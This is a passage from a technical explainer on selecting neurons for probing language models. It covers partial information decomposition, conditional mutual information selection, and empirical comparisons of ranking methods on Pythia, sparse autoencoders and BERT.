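mRMR penalises a neuron for everything it shares with the neurons already chosen, even if the shared information has nothing to do with the label, and it gives no credit for synergy. Partial information decomposition (PID) addresses both problems by dividing up the information about the label itself. The resulting parts show what a univariate score counts wrongly, and they support conditional mutual information as the rule for choosing the next neuron. But a search that adds one neuron at a time can still miss an XOR pair.

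### Four parts and three equations

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the information that two variables, X₁ and X₂, provide about a label Y into four parts:

- R, the redundancy, which each variable provides alone
- U₁, the unique information that X₁ provides and X₂ doesn't
- U₂, the unique information that X₂ provides and X₁ doesn't
- S, the synergy, which is available only from both variables together

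Each variable's own score contains its unique information and the redundancy, while the pair provides all four parts:

I(X₁;Y) = U₁ + R

I(X₂;Y) = U₂ + R

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives the conditional mutual information:

I(X₁;Y|X₂) = U₁ + S

These equations don't determine the parts, because there are four unknowns and only three known quantities. Conditional mutual information is a difference between two of the known quantities, so it adds no new constraint. Raising R and S by 0.1 bits and lowering U₁ and U₂ by the same amount turns any solution into another solution.

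The equations do fix the difference between synergy and redundancy:

S − R = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y)

Williams and Beer point out that this difference, which neuroscientists have often used to measure synergy, can hide large amounts of both redundancy and synergy. Suppose a label has four values, which record whether a text is French and whether it is formal. Two groups of neurons each contain a perfect French detector and one half of an XOR code for formality. Each group alone provides 1 bit, and together they provide 2 bits, so the difference is zero despite 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. If one group detected only French and the other only formality, the information from each group alone and from both together would be the same as before.

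### A definition of unique information

Separating such cases requires defining one of the four parts, and the equations then give the rest. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) gives one of the most popular definitions. Under this definition, X₁ has unique information if, in some decision, a person who sees only X₁ can expect a higher reward than a person who sees only X₂.

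These expected rewards depend on how each variable relates to the label, but not on how the two variables relate to each other. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore consider every joint distribution Q that leaves both relations to the label unchanged, and define

U₁ = the minimum over Q of I_Q(X₁;Y|X₂)

where I_Q is the information calculated under Q. The synergy is then the actual joint information minus the lowest joint information that any Q allows.

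Copies and XOR can be split without the definition, as long as no part can be negative. If both neurons match a balanced label exactly, neither adds information once the other is known, so U₁ + S and U₂ + S are both zero. U₁, U₂ and S must then all be zero, which leaves 1 bit of redundancy. In an XOR code, each neuron's own score is zero, so there is no redundancy or unique information, and the whole bit is synergy.

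The AND function is harder to split. Suppose two independent neurons are each active on half of the texts, and the label is "yes" only when both are active. The label is then "yes" on a quarter of the texts and has 0.811 bits of uncertainty. If a neuron is silent, the label must be "no", and if it is active, the two labels are equally likely. Each neuron therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty and has a score of 0.311 bits. The equations allow any redundancy from 0 to 0.311 bits, and synergy rises with it from 0.189 to 0.5 bits.

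We can find U₁ by imagining a distribution in which the two neurons always match. Both are silent on half of the texts, where the label is "no", and both are active on the other half, where the label is "yes" half the time. Each neuron has the same relation to the label as before, but X₁ now adds no information about the label once X₂ is known. The minimum is therefore zero, so U₁ is zero, and the other parts can be calculated from it.

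| Label | Score of each neuron | Joint information | Redundancy | Unique, each neuron | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied by both neurons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR of the neurons | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND of the neurons | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

The AND neurons are independent, so mRMR would subtract nothing for overlap, even though all the information in each neuron's score is redundant by this definition. Wollstadt and colleagues point out that overlap between two variables does not reliably indicate whether they carry redundant information about a label.

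### Synergy without an XOR code

By this definition, ordinary detectors with independent errors also have synergy. In the earlier five-neuron example, neuron A matched the label on 90% of texts and neuron C on 80%, with independent errors. Someone who sees only A could match the label exactly as often as C does by randomly reversing A's answer with probability 1/8, so C can't have unique information. The 0.105 bits that C adds to A therefore count as synergy, although C is an ordinary French detector that a univariate ranking can find.

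The same applies to the three pairs of neurons that had identical univariate scores but different noise. Neither neuron in a pair has unique information, because both have the same relation to the label. The redundancy is 0.49 bits in all three pairs, so they differ only in synergy, which is zero with perfectly correlated noise, about 0.24 bits with independent noise and about 0.51 bits with strongly anti-correlated noise.

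A large synergy value often reflects only the benefit of combining two imperfect detectors, so it is not evidence of an XOR code. Researchers can tell the two apart by also checking the neurons' individual scores, which are zero for XOR neurons.

### Choosing the next variable

Wollstadt and colleagues use PID to decide which variable to add to a set. They treat the whole chosen set as one variable, Z, and the candidate as the other, X. With U for the candidate's unique information, R for its redundancy with the set and S for its synergy with the set,

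I(X;Y) = U + R

I(X;Y|Z) = U + S

A univariate score therefore includes information that the set already provides and leaves out information that the candidate would make available in combination with the set. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the size of the error:

I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z) = R − S

The score is too high if the candidate is mostly redundant and too low if it is mostly synergistic. If R and S are equal, the score is correct by coincidence.

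For example, once A is in the set, its copy B adds only redundant information, while C also adds 0.105 bits of synergy. C therefore ranks higher by conditional mutual information, although B has the higher univariate score.

PID explains why this rule works, but a researcher can use the rule without calculating the four parts. Definitions of redundancy differ in how they divide U + S into its two terms, but the sum is always the conditional mutual information, so the choice of definition doesn't affect which variable the rule selects.

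### The selection algorithm

Wollstadt and colleagues add variables one at a time and then remove any that have become unnecessary:

1. Estimate I(X;Y|Z) for every remaining variable and find the highest value. The chosen set is empty at first, so the first round uses ordinary mutual information.
2. Shuffle the data to break any relation between the candidates and the label, repeat the estimates and record the highest one. Do this many times, for instance 200.
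3. If the real value is higher than 95% of the recorded values, add that variable and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop adding variables.
4. Find the chosen variable that adds least to the others, and remove it if its contribution isn't statistically significant. Repeat until every remaining variable makes a significant contribution.

Step 2 records the highest shuffled value because step 1 also picks the highest value. If each neuron in a layer of 4,096 useless neurons were tested separately at the 5% level, about 205 would pass. Comparing the highest values instead keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round at about 5%.

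Step 4 is necessary because later choices can make an earlier one redundant. It has to remove variables one at a time because, if the set contains two copies of the same variable, each is unnecessary given the other, and removing all unnecessary variables at once would delete both.

Wollstadt and colleagues illustrate the method with three candidate variables. The label is the sine of a hidden signal plus a little noise. The first variable is the signal plus 0.1 times a noise source. The second is a less accurate measurement of the same signal, and the third is the noise source itself.

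A univariate ranking would choose the two measurements of the signal, because the noise source has no relation to the label. The algorithm also chooses the first measurement first, but then it chooses the noise source, a suppressor that makes it possible to recover the signal exactly. Averaging in the second measurement would have reduced the error in the first by only about 6%. In the third round, the second measurement adds nothing significant, so the algorithm stops.

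### Results on harder problems

Wollstadt and colleagues compared this algorithm with a version that adds variables by their univariate scores. Their tests included three formulas by the statistician Jerome Friedman, each with irrelevant variables added, and a set of time series with two redundant inputs. They ran each test 100 times with 1,000 samples.

| Test | True variables found, conditional | True variables found, univariate | False variables chosen, conditional | False variables chosen, univariate |
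|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman I | 100% | 81.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Friedman II | 50.5% | 56.8% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Friedman III | 3.5% | 3.3% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Time series | 99.6% | 54.7% | 3.0% | 7.5% |

The first Friedman formula is

Y = 10 sin(πX₁X₂) + 20(X₃ − 0.5)² + 10X₄ + 5X₅ + noise

The univariate version mostly missed X₃ and X₅. Each explains less than a tenth of the variation in Y, so the other variables mask its effect until the calculation accounts for them. Neither interacts with another variable in the formula, so this is another example of synergy without an XOR-like interaction. Wollstadt and colleagues write that the univariate version chose more false variables here, but their table shows slightly fewer.

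On the second formula, conditional selection usually found only two of the four true variables. But when Wollstadt and colleagues tested every possible subset with a nearest-neighbour predictor, those two gave the lowest error. Leaving out the other two was therefore right for prediction, although it would give a researcher an incomplete list of the variables that affect Y.

Both versions failed on the third formula, where nearly all the information was synergistic. The one-at-a-time search may not be the only reason, because most variables made no significant contribution even when the calculation included all the others. A more thorough search of the same 1,000 samples might also have failed.

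In the time series, four inputs affect the label through their sum and three through their product, while the last two are noisy mixtures of the four summed inputs. The test's designers expected the three multiplied inputs to be uninformative individually, but these had the highest univariate scores. A large value of one factor makes the product more variable, which mutual information can detect even though the correlation is zero. Conditional selection did better mainly on the four summed inputs, which univariate selection often missed, choosing the redundant mixtures instead.

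These results support conditional selection when variables overlap or obscure one another's effects. However, Wollstadt and colleagues found no clear advantage for either version across the three Friedman formulas.

### Why the search can miss an XOR pair

The first choice depends on mutual information alone, because there is nothing yet to condition on. If the only informative variables are an XOR pair, both score zero, so the algorithm stops without choosing anything.

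Something close to this happened with data from two nested spheres. The label was which sphere a point belonged to, and the variables were the point's three coordinates. No coordinate was significantly informative alone, but each became informative when combined with at least one other, and most informative when combined with both. In theory, a single coordinate provides some information, because a value beyond the inner sphere's radius can come only from the outer sphere, but too little to pass the test here.

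Other informative neurons don't necessarily help the algorithm find a synergistic pair. In the five-neuron example, the algorithm chooses A and then C. The search then ends because B, E and F each add nothing to that set, although E and F, the XOR pair, would together provide the full bit.

If E were already in the set, F would add the missing 0.364 bits. The pruning step would then remove C and A, since E and F together determine the label, leaving the correct pair. The significance test prevents this by excluding neurons such as E, which look like noise until their partner is in the set.

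Wollstadt and colleagues suggest starting from random sets of variables, or testing pairs and larger groups, but say that both are practical only for problems with few variables. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random set of ten would include E or F about once in 205 attempts.

Testing every pair of neurons may be practical. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, at 1,000 estimates per second, testing every pair would take 2.3 hours, while testing every triple would take about 130 days. Repeating the pair search on 200 shuffled datasets, to see how high scores get by chance, would take 19 days, but a standard formula can replace the shuffling if each neuron is treated as simply active or silent. With 1,000 texts and a balanced label, there is about a 5% chance that any of the 8.4 million pairs would reach 0.03 bits by chance. A pair whose XOR determines the label carries one full bit, so it would be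 obvious.

A pair search would therefore be reasonable for a single important label, but it would miss a parity code over three or more neurons.

### Rival measures of redundancy

Researchers who want the four parts, not just a selection rule, have to choose a measure. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 proposed measures and find no consensus on which is best.

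The first dispute concerned Williams and Beer's own measure. For each value of the label, it takes the smaller of the amounts of information the two variables provide about that value, then averages these minimums. In the four-valued example, suppose one group of neurons detects only French and the other only formality. Each provides 1 bit about every value of the label, so the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, even though the groups provide different bits. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) raised this objection. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure gives no redundancy here and 1 bit of unique information for each group, which seems clearly better.

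Measures can also disagree about a yes/no label. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues, 2024) describes a measure based on what someone learns from an "or" statement. Suppose both neurons in an XOR code are silent, so the label is "no". Learning only that neuron 1 or neuron 2 is silent rules out one of the four combinations, the one where both fire. Only one of the remaining three has the label "no", so the probability of the correct label falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The redundancy is log₂(2/3), or −0.585 bits, and is the same for every combination.

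| Label | Measure | Redundancy | Unique, each neuron | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | Bertschinger and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | Shared exclusions | −0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| AND | Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND | Shared exclusions | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 |

Supporters of measures that allow negative values interpret those values as misinformation. It is still awkward for a measure to give each XOR neuron 0.585 bits of unique information when neither neuron alone predicts the label better than chance. A report that a pair of neurons has "0.4 bits of synergy" is hard to interpret unless it names the measure.

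Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that no measure of the unique, redundant and synergistic parts can keep all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information, which researchers want: values are never negative, they obey a chain rule when the label has several components, and they stay the same when a variable's values are merely renamed.

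### More than two variables

With three variables, there are also mixed parts, such as information available either from X₁ alone or from X₂ and X₃ together. The number of parts grows very quickly as more variables are added.

| Variables | Parts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 166 |
| 5 | 7,579 |
| 6 | over 7.8 million |
| 8 | over 5 × 10²² |

The parts may add up to more than the total information. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) discusses a case with three variables, two independent bits and their XOR, and a label that records all three. The label contains only 2 bits of information, because any two of the values determine the third. But each value is available either from its own variable or from the other two together, so under several widely accepted assumptions there are three separate parts of 1 bit each, which add up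 to 3 bits.

*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that changing which parts to add can't solve the problem in general, because two systems can have identical parts but different totals. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure applies only to two variables. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proves that no extension to more variables can keep every part non-negative.

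Wollstadt and colleagues avoid these problems by always comparing one candidate with the whole chosen set, which gives only four parts no matter how large the set becomes. However, these parts don't show which members of the set a candidate is redundant or synergistic with.

### Estimating the parts from real activations

The calculations above use exact probabilities, but a researcher has to estimate them from a limited number of texts. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure also requires optimising numerically over possible distributions. According to *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025), the standard method works only if the variables are discrete and have few values. Wollstadt and colleagues therefore sorted continuous variables into five levels before calculating the parts.

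Sorting activations into levels can hide synergy. In the suppressor pair from the mRMR example, the first neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2, and the second neuron adds 0.5 bits. If a researcher records only whether each neuron is active, the first neuron's activations of 1 and 2 look the same, and the second neuron adds only 0.19 bits.

Very fine levels cause the opposite problem. If every text produces a different activation, any neuron will appear to identify every French text perfectly in a table of activations and labels. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, explain that a layer with continuous activations almost always distinguishes every input, so its true mutual information with the label is the label's entropy. Sorting the activations into levels afterwards gives a number that depends on the levels chosen. They avoided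 this by training networks whose neurons could take only a few values, but researchers who study an existing language model don't have that option.

The number of samples also limits how many neurons a search can choose. With 1,000 texts, a balanced yes/no label and five levels per neuron, a useless neuron will appear to add about 0.01 bits after one neuron has been chosen, 0.07 bits after two and roughly 0.4 bits after three, because each choice multiplies the number of combinations by five. Shuffled data have the same bias, so the significance test can correct for it, but small real contributions become harder to detect.

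In another test, Wollstadt and colleagues generated data with 10 informative variables out of 50. Their algorithm found about half of these with 1,000 samples and nine with 50,000. Even when they tested only two variables, the pair of detectors with independent noise, the second variable's contribution was significant in only some runs, although it should clearly improve accuracy.

Several newer methods work directly with continuous values. The shared-exclusions method of Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues estimates probabilities from the distances between neighbouring data points. Its results depend on the relative scales of the variables, so a researcher would have to decide how to rescale neurons with very different ranges of activation. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) use neural networks to estimate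 the unique, redundant and synergistic parts, as defined by Bertschinger and colleagues, for image and text inputs. This works only when there is a fixed list of possible answers.

*Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives formulas for any number of variables that require only their covariances. This makes the calculation much easier, but it assumes that the variables and the label are jointly normally distributed, and a yes/no label isn't normally distributed. In a balanced XOR code, every covariance between the two neurons and the label is zero, so the formulas would give zero information, including zero synergy.

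## Six selection methods compared on Pythia

The examples so far show that ranking neurons one at a time can fail badly, but not how much this matters in a real language model. Gurnee and colleagues provided fairly direct evidence in 2023 by comparing probes built on neurons chosen in six ways. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The features included the language of a text, parts of speech, two-word phrases and the occupations of named people. Each method chose one to eight neurons from a layer. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a new logistic-regression probe to the chosen neurons, so the methods differed only in which neurons they picked. They took the F1 score from the best layer for each feature and model, then averaged these scores.

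### The six methods

One method picks neurons at random as a baseline. Three others rank neurons individually, one by mean difference, one by mutual information, and one by the F-statistic, a version of Fisher's ratio of between-class to within-class variance.

In the eight-text table from the start, neuron A has an F-statistic of 2 and neuron B has 9, so B ranks first, as it does by correlation. With two classes, the F-statistic always gives the same order as the absolute correlation.

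L1-regularised logistic regression is the method, described earlier, that fits one penalised probe to all the candidate neurons and keeps those with the largest weights. It minimises

prediction loss + λ × Σ |wⱼ|

where wⱼ is the weight on neuron j and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A second near-copy of a neuron hardly lowers the prediction loss, so the penalty tends to push its weight towards zero.

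Optimal sparse probing is the exact search mentioned earlier. It fits a support vector machine with at most k non-zero weights. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that penalises examples on the wrong side of its boundary or too close to it. Given enough time, the algorithm can prove that no other set of k neurons has a lower penalised loss on the training data.

### Mean difference wins with one neuron and loses with eight

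| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 regression | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
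| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

L1 regression is the worst of the five real methods when k = 1. This makes sense because a neuron's weight in a large probe measures what it contributes alongside the other neurons, not how well it predicts alone. A suppressor, for example, could have the largest weight.

L1 regression overtakes mean difference by k = 3 and leads by 0.016 at k = 8. Five neurons chosen by L1 regression do as well as eight chosen by mean difference, which is what redundancy would produce.

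Optimal sparse probing gives clearer evidence of this. It chose only from the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences, so its advantage of 0.012 over mean difference at k = 8 comes from how it combined neurons that already ranked highly on their own. Most likely it avoided redundant neurons, though some of the gain could come from pairs whose noise cancels.

Optimal sparse probing falls slightly behind L1 regression from k = 6 onwards, despite its guarantee. L1 regression had 1,024 candidates, while optimal sparse probing had 50, and its exact search often hit the one-minute limit at larger k. The guarantee also applies to the training loss, which includes a fairly strong penalty on large weights, rather than to the F1 score on new texts.

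Mutual information does no better than mean difference at any k. It can detect relations that mean difference misses, but these are of little use here because the final probe is linear.

On average, ranking neurons one at a time performs only slightly worse than selecting them jointly. At k = 8, mean difference beats random choice by 0.135 and L1 regression beats it by 0.151, so mean difference achieves about 89% of the improvement in a small fraction of the time. Gurnee and colleagues describe the top methods as always within 1% of one another, which slightly understates the gap, since L1 regression and mutual information are 2 points apart at k = 8.

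"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" recommends mean difference when speed matters most and optimal sparse probing when a guarantee is needed. For comparing many values of k, it suggests adaptive thresholding, which repeatedly fits a probe, drops the neurons with the smallest weights and refits the probe to the rest.

### What the comparison could not detect

To save computing time, Gurnee and colleagues kept only the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest mean differences for the feature before running any method. This was half of each layer's 2,048 neurons in Pythia 70M, a quarter of each layer in Pythia 410M, and one in 16 neurons in Pythia 6.9B. For optimal sparse probing, they then cut the set further to 50 neurons, or 0.3% of a layer in the largest model.

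The filter would usually have removed suppressors and neurons in balanced XOR codes before L1 regression could give them a weight. Some could have passed by chance, especially in the smallest model, or because their activations were so large that a slight imbalance in the data gave them a sizeable mean difference.

Without the filter, the comparison would fairly test suppressors but still not XOR codes, because the final linear probe couldn't use them. The results are therefore good evidence about redundancy but very little evidence about synergy.

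The filter also affects two other comparisons. The "random" neurons probably came from the 1,024 with the largest mean differences, so neurons drawn from the whole layer would presumably score lower than 0.573 and 0.755. The F-statistic agrees with mean difference partly because the filter had already removed accurate neurons with small activations, on which the two scores would disagree most.

Averages over so many features can also hide large differences. A mean gap of 0.016 could come from a gap of 0.016 on every feature, or from a gap of 0.16 on one feature in ten and none on the rest. For the compound words, single neurons already separated the classes almost perfectly, so a better method could hardly improve on the ranking.

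For other features, eight neurons are far too few for any method. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for whether a factual statement was false, sparse probes did badly. Accuracy kept rising until the probes used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. The filter had kept only 1,024 neurons, so the levelling-off may not reflect how widely the model spreads the information.

### Mean difference is still in use

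Researchers have continued to use mean difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski took their procedure and 113 yes/no tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). The tasks cover topics such as sentiment, code and toxicity. Shabalin and Piotrowski ranked units by absolute mean difference on the training examples, kept between 1 and 32 of them, and fitted a penalised logistic regression.

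In all eight models tested, the model's own neurons worked better for probing than the units of a transcoder, a second network that imitates an MLP layer using a small number of active units. The gap shrank as k, the number of neurons or units used, grew. On Llama 3.1 8B, the top neuron had a mean AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.843 for the top unit of one transcoder. With 16 of each, the scores were 0.925 and 0.911.

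Across the eight models, raising k from 1 to 16 increased scores by 0.04 to 0.05 for neurons and by 0.06 to 0.08 for transcoder units. Neurons may have gained less because the top 16 neurons are more redundant with one another than the top 16 transcoder units are. If so, a univariate ranking makes neurons look worse at k = 16 than they are. But neurons also started with higher scores, which left them less room to improve. Selecting the 16 neurons jointly, and doing the same for the 16 transcoder units, would help separate these explanations.

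The same study found little redundancy among neurons that detect two-word phrases. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron for a phrase had a mean AUC between 0.85 and 0.89, while the top eight together reached 0.98 to 0.99. Combining neurons helps this much because several respond to the phrase but make different mistakes, as with "social security" in Pythia.

Copies don't matter for some purposes. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating concepts inside language models, scores each sparse-autoencoder unit by how well its activation separates examples of a concept from other text, and keeps the top 16. It then generates new activations by sampling from these units' directions, assuming that any of these directions will stay within the concept. A second copy is therefore harmless, but including a suppressor would be a mistake because its direction represents something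 else.

### Choosing units in sparse autoencoders

Gurnee and colleagues could not compare the rankings with an exhaustive search because a Pythia layer has too many possible sets of neurons. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) made an exhaustive search feasible by using very small sparse autoencoders on artificial data made up of clusters of points in two dimensions. An autoencoder with eight units per dimension has only 16 units, and so 65,535 possible sets.

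Unlike a linear probe, the rule for combining units in this comparison counts a point as part of a cluster only if all the selected units are active. Adding an exact copy of a selected unit therefore changes nothing, and adding any other unit can shrink the region counted as the cluster but never enlarge it. The rule also can't subtract one activation from another, so it can't make use of suppressors, and it can't express XOR.

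Some clusters still need several units. For one cluster surrounded by others, the best single unit had an F1 of only 0.405, because each unit accepts everything on one side of a straight line. Seven units together reached 0.887 by cutting off the neighbours on different sides. Zhang and colleagues could still find these seven by ranking units on their individual F1 scores, because each scored high enough alone to appear in the ranking.

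In a comparison with greedy forward selection and exhaustive search, this ranking's best F1 was only slightly lower than that of exhaustive search, but it needed more units to reach that score. On Pythia, mean difference similarly needed eight neurons to match five chosen by L1 regression.

On real data (photographs in ten classes and review sentences with star ratings), the results depended on the type of autoencoder. When each unit switched on independently of the others, the ranking needed the fewest units to reach roughly the same F1 as the other methods. When only a fixed number of units could be active at once, sparse logistic regression needed the fewest, although the ranking usually reached the highest F1. Zhang and colleagues call the ranking near-optimal, but they ran the exhaustive search only on the artificial clusters, so on the real data they compared the ranking only with other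 shortcuts.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) instead uses a greedy method to match autoencoder units to 312 labelled attributes of birds in photographs. After choosing each unit, it removes what that unit already explains before choosing the next, so it is unlikely to add a copy of a unit already in the set. Half of the attributes needed at most five units, and very few needed more than ten.

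Greedy selection still depends heavily on how it scores the first unit. The study compares versions of

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

where β = 1 gives the ordinary F1 and β = 0.5 gives more importance to precision. Choosing by F1 produced a good match with the first unit but tended to stall. Choosing by F₀.₅ started more slowly and usually ended higher once the set was large enough.

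For example, suppose one unit has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 0.9, and another has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6. The first unit has the higher F1 (0.79 to 0.75), but the second has the higher F₀.₅ (0.88 to 0.73). If activity in any selected unit counts as a "yes", units added later can catch examples that the first one missed but can't undo its false alarms. The more precise unit is therefore the better one to start with, even though its F1 is lower.

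### When random neurons do almost as well

Random neurons did much worse than chosen ones in Pythia, but the gap between random neurons and those chosen by mean difference roughly halved, from 0.259 at k = 1 to 0.135 at k = 8. Later studies used much larger sets, and in some of them the gap disappeared.

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a medical question incorrectly. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and about 21,000 questions per model. They ranked the neurons in a layer by individual AUC and compared probes trained on the top neurons with probes trained on random ones.

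| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 |

The selected neurons did clearly better only in sets smaller than about 50, and the difference disappeared by about 300 neurons. A probe on the whole layer, with 11,008 or 14,336 neurons, did worse than one on 500 random neurons, presumably because a probe with so many weights overfits.

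The separation formula can reproduce this pattern. Suppose that a layer contains one shared signal that would predict the label with 84.1% accuracy, and that every neuron mixes this signal with independent noise of its own. If the shared signal accounts for a fraction ρ of a neuron's variance within each class, n such neurons have

D² = 4nρ / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Let ρ be 0.5 for the top-ranked neurons and 0.02 for random ones.

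| Neurons in the probe | Top-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 83.0% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 83.9% | 76.1% |
| 500 | 84.1% | 83.0% |

A random neuron does barely better than chance, but averaging 500 of them removes most of the noise specific to each neuron and leaves the signal they share. Vankadaru and colleagues found evidence of such a signal when the single direction along which the activations varied most gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.79.

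The information the neurons share may be about which dataset a question came from, however, rather than about errors. The questions came from four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron gave wrong answers to 74% of the questions in one set of medical exams but to only 5% of a set generated automatically from research papers. The published counts imply that a classifier given only the dataset of each question would have an AUC of about 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA, almost as high as the probes. Hundreds of random neurons could easily reveal the style of a question. The result for Llama is more convincing, because the dataset alone would give an AUC of only about 0.67, well below the 0.859 of the random neurons.

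This study also provides some of the evidence about suppressors that the Pythia comparison lacked. Vankadaru and colleagues fitted an L1-regularised probe to the whole layer with no mean-difference filter, so the probe could use suppressors. It kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, and its AUC was within 0.01 of the AUC for the selected neurons in every model. If suppressors were important for this label, the probe should probably have done better, although overfitting may have cancelled some of the benefit.

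In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) found a case where top-ranked neurons did worse than randomly chosen ones at predicting wrong answers to general factual questions. They ranked the neurons of all layers together by a version of mean difference that also counts how strongly each neuron affects the residual stream. Each set contained several thousand neurons, as many as the residual stream has dimensions.

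| Neurons in the probe | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Low-ranked but highly variable | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Bottom-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The ranking is informative, since the bottom-ranked neurons perform close to chance. Yet thousands of top-ranked neurons perform slightly worse than a random selection that includes many poor ones. Redundancy could explain this. Most of the top neurons came from the later layers, and Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that many of these carry overlapping information. A random set also draws on the earlier layers, so it may contain signals that the top-ranked set lacks. The linear probes may also have overfitted more on the top-ranked neurons, because they used activations without rescaling them. Without rescaling, a penalty on large weights restrains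 neurons with large activations less, and the ranking favours such neurons.

The probes on low-ranked neurons are also some evidence against synergy among those neurons. If thousands of them had carried much linear information in combination, the probes would have scored well above 0.6. Some of the neurons could still be suppressors, because a suppressor needs a good detector whose noise it can cancel, and these sets had few or no good detectors.

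Selection still helps when the set is small. Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared selected sets of 4 to 256 neurons with random sets from the same layers in Mistral, Llama and Qwen. On a collection of trivia questions, the selected neurons did better at every size in all three models, and their advantage was largest in the smallest sets. On a collection about common misconceptions, they did better only up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama, and at no size in Qwen.

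Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, found the same pattern when probing for whether a sentence is grammatical. They used L1 regression to choose units from the residual stream at all layers and compared them with 30 random sets of the same size. Random units did reasonably well but fell further behind the chosen ones as the sets shrank, and a probe needed only about ten chosen units to work well. This is evidence that the choice of units matters in small sets, but not that ranking units one at a time would choose them well, because L1 regression chooses units jointly.

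If many different sets of neurons predict a label equally well, we learn little about a particular neuron from its high rank. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons once by their raw activations and once by the size of their contribution to the layer's output. The two rankings almost always gave AUCs within 0.003 of each other, but their top 50 lists shared only one to four neurons.

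## Rankings in BERT: predicting a label and changing the output

Two sets of neurons can predict a label equally well but affect the model's output by different amounts. Some of the most direct evidence comes from research on BERT, a model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. In this research, "neuron" means any of the 768 numbers that a layer of BERT passes on for each word, not only the MLP units that Gurnee and colleagues scored in Pythia. The labels are mostly for grammatical attributes, such as tense, number and gender.

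Antverg and Belinkov compared ranking neurons by mean difference with two rankings that take the other neurons into account. Those two were usually better for predicting attributes, while mean difference was usually better for changing the model's output.

### Greedy selection with a single probe

Greedy forward selection normally requires a new probe for every candidate at every step. As *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) points out, choosing the first of BERT's 768 neurons takes 768 probes, and choosing the second takes another 767. Choosing 50 neurons takes about 37,000 probes for one attribute in one language.

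Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoid this with a probe that they fit only once. For each value of an attribute, such as past tense, they fit a multivariate normal distribution to the activations of words with that value. The distribution consists of each neuron's average activation and the covariance of every pair of neurons. The probe then applies Bayes' rule:

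p(value | activations) = p(activations | value) × p(value) / p(activations)

This distribution also gives the distribution for any smaller set of neurons. To get a probe for neurons 3, 40 and 512, the researcher keeps their averages, variances and covariances with one another and ignores the rest. The algorithm first picks the neuron whose probe gives the correct labels of held-out words the highest probability, then the neuron that raises that probability most when added to the first, and so on.

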